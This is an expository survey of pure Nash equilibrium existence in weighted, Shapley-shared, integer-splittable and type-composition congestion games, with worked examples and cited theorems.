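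Neither way of rounding this equilibrium gives a pure Nash equilibrium. If all of player 2's weight goes to $\{b\}$, the price there rises to 25 and she wants to leave. If it all goes to $\{a,c\}$, resource $b$ is empty and player 1 wants to move to $\{b,c\}$.

Two large players who can split their weight also have an equilibrium, though a different one. If $b$ costs 5 at every load up to 1, each player sends $7/12$ of a unit of weight through $b$ and the rest through $a$ in this equilibrium. The price of $b$ is then only $8\tfrac13$, but neither player sends more through it, because doing so would raise the price on the weight she already has on $b$.

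### The order of arrival

Rosenthal's proof adds up the cost each player faces on arrival. This total is the same whatever order the players arrive in, so the proof can treat any player as the last to arrive. When players have unequal weights, the total can depend on the order.

Suppose both players use $b$ and each records her weight times the price on arrival. The total is $1 \times 5 + 2 \times 25 = 55$ if player 1 arrives first and $2 \times 25 + 1 \times 25 = 75$ if player 2 does. To measure a player's saving from leaving, we need the total with that player last, which is 55 for player 2 and 75 for player 1, but a potential function must have a single value that works for both.

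In general, let players of weight $u$ and $v$ join a resource that already carries load $x$. The total is the same in both orders if

$$v\,[c(x+u+v) - c(x+v)] = u\,[c(x+u+v) - c(x+u)].$$

The left side is how much the first player's presence raises the second player's cost, and the right side is how much the second player's presence raises the first player's cost. The four-move test for an exact potential requires these two amounts to be equal. If they are equal for every pair of weights and every $x$, the order never matters, because repeatedly swapping neighbours can turn any order into any other.

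### Affine and exponential costs

An affine price, $c_e(x) = \alpha_e x + \beta_e$, passes the test, since both sides equal $\alpha_e uv$. Adding up the players' records then gives

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_e \Big( \frac{\alpha_e}{2}\Big(x_e^2 + \sum_{i \text{ uses } e} w_i^2\Big) + \beta_e x_e \Big).$$

When a player moves, we can treat her as the last to arrive on every resource she leaves or joins. Her move then changes $\Phi$ by exactly as much as it changes her cost, so $\Phi$ is an exact potential. Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis (2005) used this argument to prove that every weighted congestion game with affine costs has a pure equilibrium.

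For example, suppose players 1 and 2, with weights 1 and 2, choose between two roads whose prices equal their loads. If they share a road, $\Phi = (9 + 5)/2 = 7$, and if they separate, $\Phi = 1 + 4 = 5$. If player 1 leaves the shared road, her cost falls from 3 to 1. If player 2 leaves instead, hers falls from 6 to 4. In both cases, the cost of the player who moves and $\Phi$ each fall by 2.

Without the sum of squared weights, $\Phi$ would be Beckmann's integral. That sum accounts for the congestion each player causes for herself, and it tends to zero as we divide a fixed total weight among more and more players.

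Exponential prices fail the test as written but pass it if we multiply each player's price by a factor $g(w)$ other than her weight. A positive factor doesn't change which of her strategies is cheapest. For $c_e(x) = a_e e^{\varphi x} + b_e$ with $\varphi > 0$, the factor $g(w) = 1 - e^{-\varphi w}$ works. The exponential part of a player's record is then

$$(1 - e^{-\varphi w})\,a_e e^{\varphi x} = a_e\big(e^{\varphi x} - e^{\varphi(x-w)}\big),$$

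where $x$ is the load just after she arrives. This is the increase in $a_e e^{\varphi x}$ that her arrival causes, so the records add up to $a_e(e^{\varphi x_e} - 1)$ whatever the order. The constant part $b_e$ adds $b_e\,g(w)$ for each user, again in any order. If $\varphi$ is negative, we reverse the sign of the factor. The result is a weighted potential.

The factor must be the same on every resource a player might use, so all resources must have the same $\varphi$. Affine and exponential prices can't be mixed either, because affine prices require the factor $w$.

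### The Harks–Klimm theorem

Harks and Klimm proved that no other continuous cost functions guarantee an equilibrium in every game with three or more players. They call a set of cost functions consistent if every weighted congestion game that uses only functions from the set has a pure equilibrium.

| Number of players | A set of continuous cost functions is consistent exactly when |
|---|---|
| Two | each function never falls or never rises, and any two non-constant functions satisfy $c_1(x) = a\,c_2(x) + b$ for some constants $a$ and $b$ |
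| Three or more | all are affine, or all have the form $a_c e^{\varphi x} + b_c$ with the same $\varphi$ |

In both cases, the same condition also guarantees the finite improvement property. The condition for three or more players is necessary even when there are exactly three.

With only two players, the order of arrival matters only on a resource that both use and no one else does, so the symmetry condition needs to hold only at $x = 0$. If the players have weights $u$ and $v$ and the cost function $c$ is strictly rising, the factors $c(u+v) - c(v)$ for the first player and $c(u+v) - c(u)$ for the second satisfy it. The same factors work for every $a\,c + b$, since this change multiplies both sides of the condition by $a$. In the game with resources $a$, $b$ and $c$, no pair of positive factors works. On $b$, player 1's presence doesn't change player 2's price, while player 2's presence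 raises player 1's price by 20. On $c$, each raises the other's price by 10.

Harks and Klimm prove that the conditions are necessary by constructing games without an equilibrium. Suppose a price is 1 at load 1, 3 at load 2 and 2 at load 3. If players of weight 1 and 2 choose between two such resources, the lighter player prefers to be alone and the heavier one prefers to share. The heavier player therefore keeps following the lighter one, and there is no equilibrium. For any continuous price function that both rises and falls, some pair of weights produces the same chase.

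They then extend this to combinations of functions. In their construction, the two players' strategies overlap in a different group of resources in each of the four allocations. Choosing the costs in each group makes the players behave as if they faced a sum or difference of several cost functions. If any such combination both rises and falls, there is a game without an equilibrium. In the earlier counterexample, neither price ever falls, but the price of $b$ minus the price of $c$ rises and then falls, taking the values 5, 25 and 15 at loads 1, 2 and 3.

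A third player who has only one strategy adds a fixed load $\delta$ to some of the resources. The other two then face both $c(x)$ and $c(x+\delta)$, so by the two-player condition

$$c(x+\delta) = a\,c(x) + b$$

for all $x$, with constants that may depend on $\delta$. Now look at the cost at equally spaced loads, $\delta$ apart. Subtracting the equation at one load from the equation at the next shows that each increase in cost is $a$ times the one before. If $a = 1$, the increases are equal and the function is affine at these loads. Otherwise they grow or shrink by a constant ratio, and the function is exponential. Harks and Klimm use ever finer spacing and continuity to extend this to all loads.

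They work out an example with $c(x) = x^3$ on six resources, where players 1, 2 and 3 have weights 1, 2 and 1.

- Player 1 chooses resources 1, 2 and 3, or 4, 5 and 6.
- Player 2 chooses resources 1, 2 and 4, or 3, 5 and 6.
- Player 3 always uses resources 3 and 4.

If players 1 and 2 both take their first strategy or both take their second, their unit costs are 62 and 81. Otherwise the costs are 66 and 80. Player 1 wants to match player 2's choice and player 2 wants to avoid a match, so one of them can always lower their cost by switching, and there is no pure equilibrium.

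The theorem covers the costs traffic engineers often use, which grow with the fourth power of the load, and the delays used in queueing models of telecommunication links, which have the form $1/(u - x)$, where $u$ is the link's capacity. With either kind of cost, some three-player games have no pure equilibrium. Two-player games with these queueing delays always have one if all links have the same capacity.

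A set of cost functions is inconsistent if even one game with those costs has no pure Nash equilibrium, and Harks and Klimm may choose the weights and strategies for that game freely. Inconsistency therefore does not imply that most games with such costs lack an equilibrium. Their results still hold for directed networks with positive costs, where each player chooses a path between her own two points. In undirected networks, the condition for three or more players is necessary when there are at least four players, but Harks and Klimm leave the three-player case open.

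### Sharing the bill by Shapley value

We can also keep the joint costs and change how users share them. Kollias and Roughgarden charge each user of a resource her Shapley value, which is the amount by which she raises the joint cost when she arrives, averaged over all orders in which the users could arrive. These shares always add up to the joint cost.

In one of their examples, players of weight 1 and 2 share a resource with price $x^2$, so the joint cost is 27. Player 1 pays 1 if she comes first and $27 - 8 = 19$ if she comes last, an average of 10. Player 2 pays 8 if she comes first and $27 - 1 = 26$ if she comes last, an average of 17. Shares proportional to weight would be 9 and 18.

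Suppose the players arrive in a fixed order, and each records her share of the joint cost among the players present when she arrives.

| Sharing rule | Total if player 1 arrives first | Total if player 2 arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 + 18 = 19 | 8 + 9 = 17 |
| Shapley | 1 + 17 = 18 | 8 + 10 = 18 |

Kollias and Roughgarden prove that with Shapley shares the total does not depend on the order in which players arrive, for any joint cost and any number of players. They note that this is a special case of a result by Hart and Mas-Colell. We can therefore treat any player as the last to arrive, and Rosenthal's proof works again.

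The rule restores an equilibrium to the game with resources $a$, $b$ and $c$. When both players use $b$, the joint cost is 75 and the Shapley shares are 15 and 60 instead of 25 and 50. When both use $c$, the shares are 15 and 15 instead of 10 and 20. The shares on $a$ stay at 20 and 40.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 pays | Player 2 pays | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a\}$ | $\{b\}$ | 20 | 50 | 70 |
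| $\{a\}$ | $\{a,c\}$ | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| $\{b,c\}$ | $\{a,c\}$ | 20 | 55 | 60 |
| $\{b,c\}$ | $\{b\}$ | 15 | 60 | 65 |

The second and third rows are both pure equilibria. Player 1 is indifferent between them, and player 2 would have a higher cost if it switched in either.

Shapley shares also explain why affine prices guarantee a pure equilibrium under proportional sharing. With a price of $\alpha x + \beta$, a player of weight $w$ who arrives at load $y$ raises the joint cost by $\alpha(2yw + w^2) + \beta w$. On average, half the weight of the other users arrives before her, so if the final load is $L$, then $2y$ averages $L - w$. Her expected payment is therefore $w(\alpha L + \beta)$, which is her proportional share. Exponential prices require a weighted Shapley value, in which some orders of arrival are more likely than others. Proportional shares are then weighted Shapley shares in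 which a player of weight $w$ has Shapley weight $w/(1 - e^{-\varphi w})$.

Kollias and Roughgarden also use a weighted Shapley value when players share a fixed cost. The first player to arrive causes the whole cost, so if all orders were equally likely, everyone would pay the same regardless of weight. To make heavier players pay more, they draw for each player $i$ an exponentially distributed random number with mean $w_i$. A player's share of the cost is the probability that her number is the largest.

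The potential on each resource is the bill times the expected value of the largest number. A new user raises the largest number only if hers exceeds all the others, and because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the average increase is then $w_i$. So the potential rises by $w_i$ times her share of the bill.

For two users these shares are proportional to weight, which is why proportional sharing of fixed bills always gives an equilibrium with two players. For three users the shares can differ from proportional ones. With weights 1, 2 and 1, they are $7/30$, $16/30$ and $7/30$ of the bill instead of one quarter, one half and one quarter. With three or more players, a game with proportional sharing of fixed bills may have no pure equilibrium.

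Shapley shares can raise the total cost of the worst equilibrium. Kollias and Roughgarden compare that cost with the lowest possible total when prices are polynomials with non-negative coefficients. For affine prices, the worst-case ratio is 2.618 under both rules. For polynomials of degree 4, it is about 1,118 with Shapley shares and 277 with proportional shares, where the proportional figure covers only games that have an equilibrium. They call the extra inefficiency modest, which describes how the ratios grow with the degree better than it describes this fourfold gap. Shapley shares also require someone who can set the charges. A ferry company can bill its customers by Shapley value, but nobody can redistribute delay among drivers without adding tolls.

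### When a potential is necessary

Shapley shares guarantee an equilibrium by creating a potential. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) prove in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing* that any cost-sharing rule that guarantees an equilibrium in every game must also create a potential.

In their model, each resource has a joint cost that depends on the set of its users, and a rule determines what each user pays. Resources with the same joint cost function must use the same rule. The joint cost functions are fixed, but the players' strategies can be any sets of resources. Every such game has an equilibrium exactly when the rule is a generalised weighted Shapley value of the total it collects, where "generalised" means that the rule may also rank players in priority classes. All such rules produce a weighted potential or a slight variation of one.

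A marginal contribution rule charges each player the difference between the joint cost with her and without her. Total joint cost is then an exact potential, so an equilibrium always exists, but the charges need not add up to the joint cost. In the example with price $x^2$, the players would pay 19 and 26, a total of 45 for a joint cost of 27. A rule that collects the joint cost exactly and always guarantees an equilibrium has to be a generalised weighted Shapley value of that cost.

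For any rule outside this family, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues construct a game without an equilibrium. Suppose two players use the same resource. Under a weighted Shapley rule, each pays what they would pay alone, plus a share of the difference between their joint cost and the sum of their standalone costs. Sharing the resource therefore makes both worse off or both better off. If some other rule makes one worse off and the other better off, we can let them choose between two copies of the resource. There is then no equilibrium, because the player who gains from sharing always moves to join the other, who always moves away.

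The theorem still allows a game to have an equilibrium without a potential. Ann and Ben's game, in which they had personal costs on three roads, had two equilibria and no potential. The theorem also assumes that every possible set of strategies is allowed. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues note that other rules can guarantee an equilibrium if, for instance, each player may use only one resource at a time.

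### Jobs that share a machine

Feldman and Tamir's *Conflicting Congestion Effects in Resource Allocation Games* studies such a case in scheduling. Jobs of different lengths choose among identical machines, each with an activation cost $B$. A job's cost is the total length of the jobs on its machine plus its share of $B$. There are always enough machines for every job to have its own.

If jobs on the same machine split $B$ equally, a pure Nash equilibrium may not exist. Suppose two jobs have lengths 1 and 10, and $B = 4$. Their costs are 5 and 14 on separate machines, and $11 + 2 = 13$ each on the same machine. The long job therefore gains by joining the short one, and the short job gains by leaving.

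With proportional shares, the costs on a shared machine are $11 + 4/11 \approx 11.4$ for the short job and $11 + 40/11 \approx 14.6$ for the long one. Both are better off apart, so separate machines are an equilibrium. The proportional rule reduces the short job's share of the activation cost, but not by nearly enough to make up for waiting with the long job. The long job bears most of the activation cost even on a shared machine, so sharing saves it little.

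Feldman and Tamir prove that an equilibrium always exists under proportional shares. Their algorithm assigns every job of length $B$ or more to its own machine. It then goes through the shorter jobs from longest to shortest and puts each on the least loaded machine, using the fewest machines that keep every load at or below $B$.

Even so, the jobs can keep moving forever. Suppose $B = 72$, with two jobs of length 10 on one machine and jobs of length 10 and 20 on another. The long job moves to the first machine, which lowers its cost from 78 to 76. One of the short jobs there then moves to the second machine, lowering its cost from 58 to 56. Each machine now has the same job lengths as the other had at the start, so the two moves can repeat forever and the game has no potential, even though both moves are best replies. The game still has a pure Nash equilibrium, since no job gains by leaving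 when all four share one machine.

This doesn't contradict the case for Shapley shares or the finding that potentials are necessary. Proportional sharing applies only to the activation cost here, since every job on a machine incurs the full load regardless of its length. Equal sharing of $B$ is the Shapley value for the activation cost, but the rule for the whole cost isn't a Shapley rule. An equilibrium exists under proportional shares even without a potential because each job uses one machine and all machines are identical.

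### Strategies and networks that guarantee an equilibrium

If every strategy is a single resource and prices never fall as the load rises, weighted players always reach an equilibrium. The proof lists the prices that the players pay, from highest to lowest. When a player moves to a lower price, only players at her new resource can end up paying more, and the price they now share with her is lower than the one she paid before. The list therefore comes earlier in dictionary order after each move, so improving moves must end.

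This argument applies only when all players face the same prices. Milchtaich (2009), in *Weighted Congestion Games With Separable Preferences*, adds a fixed cost that may differ by player and resource. His example with eight players and five resources has no pure equilibrium, even though the load-dependent part of the cost rises in the same way for everyone. If that part is linear, an equilibrium always exists, because the affine potential can include fixed personal costs.

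Restricting each player to a single resource also fails to guarantee an equilibrium if some prices rise with the load and others fall. Harks and Klimm give a three-player game of this kind without an equilibrium, but they prove that one exists if every player can use every resource. For prices that never fall as the load grows, they report a result of Ackermann and colleagues that extends the guarantee from single resources to matroid bases. No broader condition on the strategy sets guarantees an equilibrium for all such prices.

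Milchtaich asks which networks guarantee an equilibrium for weighted players, whatever their weights and however prices rise with traffic. All players travel between the same two points, but some roads may be closed to some players. Networks of parallel roads guarantee an equilibrium, however many roads they have. The only other networks that do are essentially those made from three parallel roads by moving the ends of one road, and those made by joining networks with this guarantee end to end. The first kind includes the Wheatstone network, in which a cross-link joins the midpoints of two routes. If a single road is added to any network of the first kind, an equilibrium may not exist.

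Joining networks end to end preserves the existence of an equilibrium. A player's choice in one part doesn't affect her costs in the others, so an equilibrium in each part gives an equilibrium for the whole. But improving moves may no longer end, because a player can change roads in two parts at once and accept a loss in one for a larger gain in the other. In Milchtaich's example, players of weight 1 and 2 pass through two pairs of parallel roads. Each road costs $\sqrt{x}$ in the first pair and $0.35x$ in the second. If they have to share a road somewhere, player 1 prefers to share in the second pair and player 2 in the first. They can take turns switching roads in both pairs forever, even though never sharing a road would be an equilibrium.

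When every player can use every road, more networks guarantee a pure Nash equilibrium, but Milchtaich does not determine exactly which ones. He also proves that every finite game is equivalent to some weighted network congestion game. When all players have equal weights, network congestion games represent only the games that have an exact potential.

Milchtaich shows that deciding whether a particular network outside the safe list has an equilibrium is NP-complete, even with two players who can both use every road. His proof starts with a game that has one equilibrium, in which a player is indifferent between two routes. He then attaches a second network that adds no cost only if the players can cross it on paths that don't share a road. The equilibrium remains exactly when such paths exist, and deciding whether they exist is itself NP-complete.

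## Players who control several indivisible units

A haulage firm with several lorries can send them by different roads, but each lorry must take one road. The firm has more freedom than a heavy player in a weighted game, who must keep her whole weight on one strategy, and less than a splittable player, who may divide hers in any proportions. In an integer-splittable game, each player owns a whole number of units and decides how many to place on each strategy. If player $i$ has $x_{i,e}$ units on resource $e$, where the total load is $x_e$, she pays

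$$\sum_e x_{i,e}\,c_e(x_e).$$

Splittable players have the same cost, but here every $x_{i,e}$ must be a whole number.

Suppose Ann owns two lorries and Ben owns one, and each lorry can take a tunnel or a bypass. Each lorry's delay equals the number of lorries in the tunnel if it goes that way, and $3.2 + 0.2x$ if it is one of $x$ lorries on the bypass. Three separate drivers would all take the tunnel, with a delay of 3 each, because switching to the bypass would give any of them a delay of 3.4. Ann instead sends one lorry by each route, because an owner counts the delay that her units cause each other. The delay of the lorry she moves to the bypass rises from 3 to 3.4, but the delay of her other lorry falls from 3 to 2.

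| Ann's freight | Load in the tunnel, with Ben | Total cost of Ann's freight |
|---|---|---|
| Two lorries with separate drivers | 3 | 6 |
| One player of weight 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Two whole lorries with one owner | 2 | 5.4 |
| Freight that she and Ben may each split freely | 2.25 | 5.325 |

### Rosenthal's dispatchers

*The network equilibrium problem in integers* (Rosenthal, 1973) introduced players who control several indivisible units. It came out before Rosenthal's better-known paper on congestion games, according to *Resource Competition on Integral Polymatroids* (Harks, Klimm and Peis, 2014). The earlier paper proves his existence theorem for travellers who control one unit each and shows that rounding can fail, as in the 55-player game. In its example, a shared road has a load of 3 when traffic is a continuum, but all six travellers use it in the only pure equilibrium.

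In the last part of the paper, some players control more than one unit, such as a dispatcher who wants to minimise the total cost of several taxis. In one example, player 1 sends one vehicle from $A$ to $B$, and player 2 sends two from $A$ to $C$. Two roads leave $A$. The left road goes to $B$ and costs each vehicle $2x+3$, where $x$ is the number of vehicles on it. The right road goes to $C$ and costs each vehicle 0, 6 or 7 when it carries one, two or three vehicles. A link from $B$ to $C$ costs each vehicle 4 times the number of vehicles on it, and a link from $C$ to $B$ is free, so every vehicle can start on either road.

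| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 pays | Player 2 pays | Improving move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | both left | 9 | 34 | Player 1 goes right: 9 to 0 |
| right | both left | 0 | 30 | Player 2 sends both right: 30 to 14 |
| right | both right | 7 | 14 | Player 1 goes left: 7 to 5 |
| left | both right | 5 | 12 | Player 2 sends one each way: 12 to 11 |
| left | one each way | 7 | 11 | Player 1 goes right: 7 to 6 |
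| right | one each way | 6 | 15 | Player 2 sends both right: 15 to 14 |

These are all the allocations, so the game has no pure equilibrium. Each move leads to the next row, except the last, which leads back to the third.

Player 2 does best by putting her second vehicle on the same side as player 1. If player 1 is on the left road, moving that vehicle from the left route to the right road adds $2 \times 6 - 0 = 12$ to player 2's cost on the right and saves $7 + 4 = 11$ on the left, so she keeps her vehicles apart. If player 1 is on the right road, the same move adds $2 \times 7 - 6 = 8$ and saves $5 + 4 = 9$, so she puts both vehicles on the right road. The move adds less in this case because player 1's presence has already raised the cost of player 2's first vehicle from 0 to 6, and one more vehicle raises it only to 7.

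The failure depends on player 2 owning two vehicles and being free to separate them. In the fourth row, player 1 goes left and both of player 2's vehicles go right. If the two vehicles had separate drivers, neither driver would move, since her cost would rise from 6 to 11. A single player of weight 2 wouldn't move either, since her total cost would rise from 12 to 34. But player 2 gains by moving just one vehicle, because the saving on the one that stays is larger than the increase on the one that moves.

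An equilibrium appears once the two players can split their units. Let the right road be free up to load 1, and let its cost follow straight lines between the whole-number loads above that. In equilibrium, player 1 sends 0.6 of her unit left, and player 2 sends 0.675 of her two units left. The loads on the left and right roads are 1.275 and 1.725, and the roads cost 5.55 and 4.35. A little more freight would then add to each player's total cost at the same rate on both routes:

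- For player 1, the rate is $5.55 + 0.6 \times 2 = 6.75$ on the left and $4.35 + 0.4 \times 6 = 6.75$ on the right.
- For player 2, it is $5.55 + 0.675 \times 2 + 8 \times 0.675 = 12.3$ on the left, where the last term comes from the link, and $4.35 + 1.325 \times 6 = 12.3$ on the right.

The players' costs are 5.07 and about 11.33. The right road's cost rises more slowly beyond load 2, so Rosen's theorem for splittable players doesn't cover this game, and we also have to check large shifts. Any shift that brings the right road's load to 2 or more would leave player 1 with a cost of at least 5.67, or player 2 with a cost of at least 12.17, so neither gains. A continuum of traffic has a different equilibrium, in which all of player 1's traffic and one twelfth of a unit of player 2's go left.

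### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

Dunkel and Schulz (2006), in *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games*, proved that it is strongly NP-hard to decide whether an integer-splittable network game has a pure equilibrium. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even if all the numbers are small. It also stays hard if one player owns two units and everyone else owns one. Harks and colleagues call the problem NP-complete, but Dunkel and Schulz proved only hardness. Completeness would also require a fast way to verify an equilibrium, and a player may have exponentially many ways to spread her units.

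The proof builds a game from a logical formula with $m$ clauses, each of which needs at least one of three true-or-false variables to have the required value. Two of the players have the same payoffs as Rosenthal's dispatchers, so they keep changing routes forever if left alone. A third player can stop this by joining them on the right road. Player 1 then settles on the left road, and player 2 sends both units along the right. The third player's cost is then 8, so she stays only if her other route costs at least 8.

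That other route costs 7, plus $1/m$ for each clause player on it, so it costs her 8 only if all $m$ clause players are there. A clause player's cost on that route is one half, and her alternative costs zero unless a variable player blocks it. A variable player blocks it exactly when the value he takes satisfies her clause. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium if and only if some choice of values satisfies every clause.

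### Which costs restore existence

If costs are affine, a pure equilibrium exists for any strategy sets. *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Integer–Splittable Weighted Congestion Games* (Tran-Thanh, Polukarov and colleagues, 2011) credits Meyers (2006) with a potential function for linear costs. The affine potential for weighted players also works here if we replace each weight $w_i$ with the number of units $x_{i,e}$ that player $i$ has on resource $e$.

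For costs that are not affine, Tran-Thanh and colleagues restrict the strategies so that each unit uses a single resource and each owner may spread her units over any resources available to her. They prove that a pure equilibrium exists if every cost function is increasing and convex, so that each extra unit of load raises the cost by at least as much as the one before.

Cost functions that are only convex, or that only rise with load, do not guarantee a pure equilibrium. For example, suppose one player has two units and the other has one. The first resource has costs of 12, 5 and 7 at loads 1, 2 and 3, and the second has costs of 10, 6 and 10. Both functions are convex, but neither always rises with load, and the game has no pure equilibrium.

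Their example with rising costs gives one player three units and the other player one unit. Both roads cost 3, 8, 10 and 12 per unit at loads 1 to 4. When the single unit is on the upper road, the three-unit player does best with two units there and one on the lower road, at a total cost of $2 \times 10 + 3 = 23$. One unit on the upper road and two on the lower would cost $8 + 2 \times 8 = 24$. The single unit then has a cost of 10 and could reduce it to 8 by moving to the lower road. After that move, the three-unit player does better by moving one of its upper units to the lower road too.

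These costs are semi-convex, which means that the total cost $x\,c(x)$ is convex. The total costs here are 3, 16, 30 and 48, so the increases are 13, 14 and 18. Tran-Thanh and colleagues point out that rising, semi-convex costs are enough for an equilibrium to exist when players can split their units. If we fill in the costs between whole-number loads so that $x\,c(x)$ stays convex and $c$ never falls, this game has an equilibrium in which both players split evenly.

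Harks and colleagues use a condition between semi-convexity and convexity. If others have $a$ units on a resource, an owner's $x$-th unit there adds

$$x\,c(a+x) - (x-1)\,c(a+x-1)$$

to her cost. The function $c$ is strongly semi-convex if this marginal cost never falls when $a$ or $x$ rises. In the last example, the larger owner's second unit on a road adds $16 - 3 = 13$ if she is alone there, but only $20 - 8 = 12$ if the other player is there too. On Rosenthal's right road, the corresponding fall is from 12 to 8. Strong semi-convexity rules out this reason to pursue another player.

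Every nondecreasing convex function is strongly semi-convex, and so are some nonconvex functions, such as the one equal to $x$ for loads up to 2 and $x - \tfrac14$ for loads of 3 or more. When each player controls one unit, the condition requires only that costs be nondecreasing, as in Milchtaich's theorem for player-specific cost functions.

### Integral polymatroids

Harks and colleagues also allow more complicated strategies than placing units on single resources. An integral polymatroid sets a whole-number limit $f(U)$ on how many units an owner may place on each group $U$ of resources. The limit for no resources is 0, a larger group never has a lower limit, and for any two groups

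$$f(U) + f(V) \ge f(U \cup V) + f(U \cap V).$$

This last property, submodularity, means that adding a resource to a group raises the limit by no more than adding the same resource to a smaller group within that group. A strategy is any whole-number allocation that respects every limit and has the required total.

In network design, for example, a company might need two units of bandwidth, each along a spanning tree, in a network that links every pair of three towns. A spanning tree here is any two of the three links, so the company places four units in total, with at most two on any link. It can choose loads such as $(2, 2, 0)$ or $(2, 1, 1)$. The limits on total load are 2 for a single link and 4 for any set of two or three links.

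When costs are strongly semi-convex, these limits ensure that an owner who isn't playing a best reply can always improve by moving one unit from one resource to another. But on Rosenthal's network, moving a vehicle from the right road to the left also puts it on the link.

### Adding a unit and repairing the allocation

Harks and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists in every game where the strategies form integral polymatroids and the cost functions are non-negative, nondecreasing and strongly semi-convex. The cost functions may differ between players. Their algorithm resembles Milchtaich's proof, but it adds one unit at a time rather than one player at a time.

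1. Add one unit for some owner. She puts it on the resource where it adds least to her cost, within her limits. Because a best reply for $d$ units extends to one for $d+1$, she needn't move her earlier units.
2. As in Milchtaich's proof, only owners with units on that resource can now want to move. If one of them can improve, she moves one unit to another resource. Strong semi-convexity and submodularity ensure that this single move gives her a best reply.
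3. Repeat step 2 for the resource she chose until nobody can improve, then add the next unit.

In the game with the tunnel and the bypass, Ann's two lorries arrive first and both take the tunnel, because the second adds 3 to her cost there and would add 3.4 on the bypass. Ben's lorry also takes the tunnel, at a cost of 3. Ann's second lorry now adds $2 \times 3 - 2 = 4$, so she moves it to the bypass, and nobody else wants to move.

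To show that the repairs end, Harks and colleagues give every unit a value equal to what its owner would save by removing it if its resource carried the extra unit. A move lowers the value of the unit that moves, because its owner gains. The owner's other units at the destination may rise in value, but only to the new value of the unit that joins them. The units she leaves behind do not rise, because costs never fall with load. Other owners' units keep their values, because the definition already counts the extra unit.

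Each move therefore makes the list of all values, sorted from highest to lowest, come earlier in dictionary order. In the example, the list changes from (4, 4, 3) to (3.4, 3, 3). Only finitely many lists are possible, so the moves eventually stop.

This argument depends on adding units one at a time. If all the units are present from the start and owners make arbitrary improving moves, the moves can cycle even with convex, increasing costs. Tran-Thanh and colleagues give a game in which two owners with 14 and 36 units return to their starting allocation after seven single-unit improvements, so that game has no potential function. But they also prove that in their single-resource games, some sequence of single-unit improvements leads from any allocation to an equilibrium.

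For $n$ owners with at most $\delta$ units each and $m$ resources, the algorithm of Harks and colleagues takes at most $n^{\delta+1} m^{\delta} \delta^{\delta+1}$ iterations. This bound is polynomial when $\delta$ is fixed, but grows quickly with $\delta$.

### From whole packets to a splittable equilibrium

Rounding starts with divisible loads and looks for a whole-number equilibrium. In *Equilibrium Computation in Resource Allocation Games*, Harks and Timmermans (2016) do the reverse. They divide each splittable player's load into packets of size $k$, find an equilibrium in which no packet is split, and use it to compute the splittable equilibrium exactly.

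In Ann and Ben's game, packet size matters when both can split their freight. Ben keeps all of his freight in the tunnel in each case.

| Packet size | Ann's freight in the tunnel at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1 or 1.5 |
| 1/4 | 1.25 |
| Freely splittable | 1.25 |

With packets of one half, Ann pays 5.4 in either equilibrium. With packets of one quarter, the packet equilibrium is the splittable one. Harks and Timmermans prove that such a packet size always exists if:

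- each player divides her freight among single resources
- each cost is affine with a positive slope, though different players may have different costs on the same resource
- all the slopes, constants and demands are rational numbers.

Under these conditions the splittable equilibrium is unique. If we know which resources each player uses, the equilibrium is the solution of a system of linear equations, because each player's marginal costs must be equal on the resources she uses and her loads must add up to her demand. The coefficients are rational, so the loads are rational too, and some packet size divides all of them exactly.

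We can't compute that packet size without knowing which resources are in use, but we can compute a lower bound $b$ on it. Any positive load that a player puts on a resource in equilibrium is at least $b$. Harks and Timmermans show that, with $m$ resources, a packet equilibrium differs from the splittable one by less than $mk$ in the total load on any resource and by less than $m^2k$ in any one player's load there. They choose $k$ so that $m^2k$ is half of $b$. A player then uses a resource in the splittable equilibrium exactly when they put at least $m^2k$ on it in the packet equilibrium. Solving the linear equations for the resources each player uses gives the exact equilibrium.

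The required packets may be so small that their number is exponential in the length of the game's description, so adding them one at a time would take too long. Harks and Timmermans therefore start with packets larger than any player's demand and repeatedly halve them. After each halving, they restore the equilibrium and add at most one packet per player. Equilibria for packet sizes $2k$ and $k$ are close together, so each restoration and the method as a whole take a polynomial number of moves.

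With other convex costs, the splittable equilibrium may have irrational loads, which no rational packet size can match. Small packets still give an approximate equilibrium. *Computing Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games with Convex Costs* (2018) proves that if the costs and their derivatives change at a bounded rate, then for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a packet size at which no player in the packet equilibrium could save more than $\epsilon$ by splitting her freight differently.

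Harks extends the exact method from single resources to polymatroids with whole-number limits, again for rational affine costs with positive slopes. With these limits, a packet of size 2 can't fit on a resource with a limit of 1, so the method raises the limits to multiples of the packet size while packets are large and returns to the true limits when packets reach size 1. The method also requires the splittable equilibrium to be unique, which Harks proves for all polymatroids when costs are continuously differentiable, strictly increasing and convex.

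In general networks, players' strategies need not form polymatroids, and a splittable equilibrium need not be unique even if all players face the same costs. Harks cites a proof by Klimm and Warode that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete when players have their own affine costs.

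## Costs set by the mix of types at a player's own resource

Some players care more about who else uses a resource than about how crowded it is. A family may choose a school by the share of pupils from its own ethnic group. A miller looks for a town with many bakers to sell flour to and few competing millers. These players face type-proportion costs, which depend on the fraction of players at a resource who belong to each type.

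Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues (2026), in *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games*, study a broad class of such games. Each of $n$ players belongs to one of $q$ types and picks one resource from her own list of permitted ones. Let $n_s$ be the number of players at resource $s$ and $n_s^t$ the number of them who are of type $t$. A player of type $t$ at $s$ counts herself in both numbers and has the payoff

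$$u = \frac{n_s - n_s^t}{n_s^t},$$

which is the number of players of other types for each player of her own. In a type-composition game, either every player wants this ratio to be as high as possible or every player wants it to be as low as possible. Since $1 + u = n_s/n_s^t$, a player who wants a high ratio wants her own type's share, $n_s^t/n_s$, to be low, and we can treat that share as her cost.

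### Why Rosenthal's potential does not apply

Rosenthal's potential adds up a resource's cost at each load, so each load must have a single cost. A town with two bakers and one miller has a load of 3, but the own-type share is $2/3$ for a baker and $1/3$ for the miller. If a second miller replaced one baker, the load would still be 3, but the two shares would swap, and so would the costs. Milchtaich's personal cost functions don't cover this case either, because they depend only on the load.

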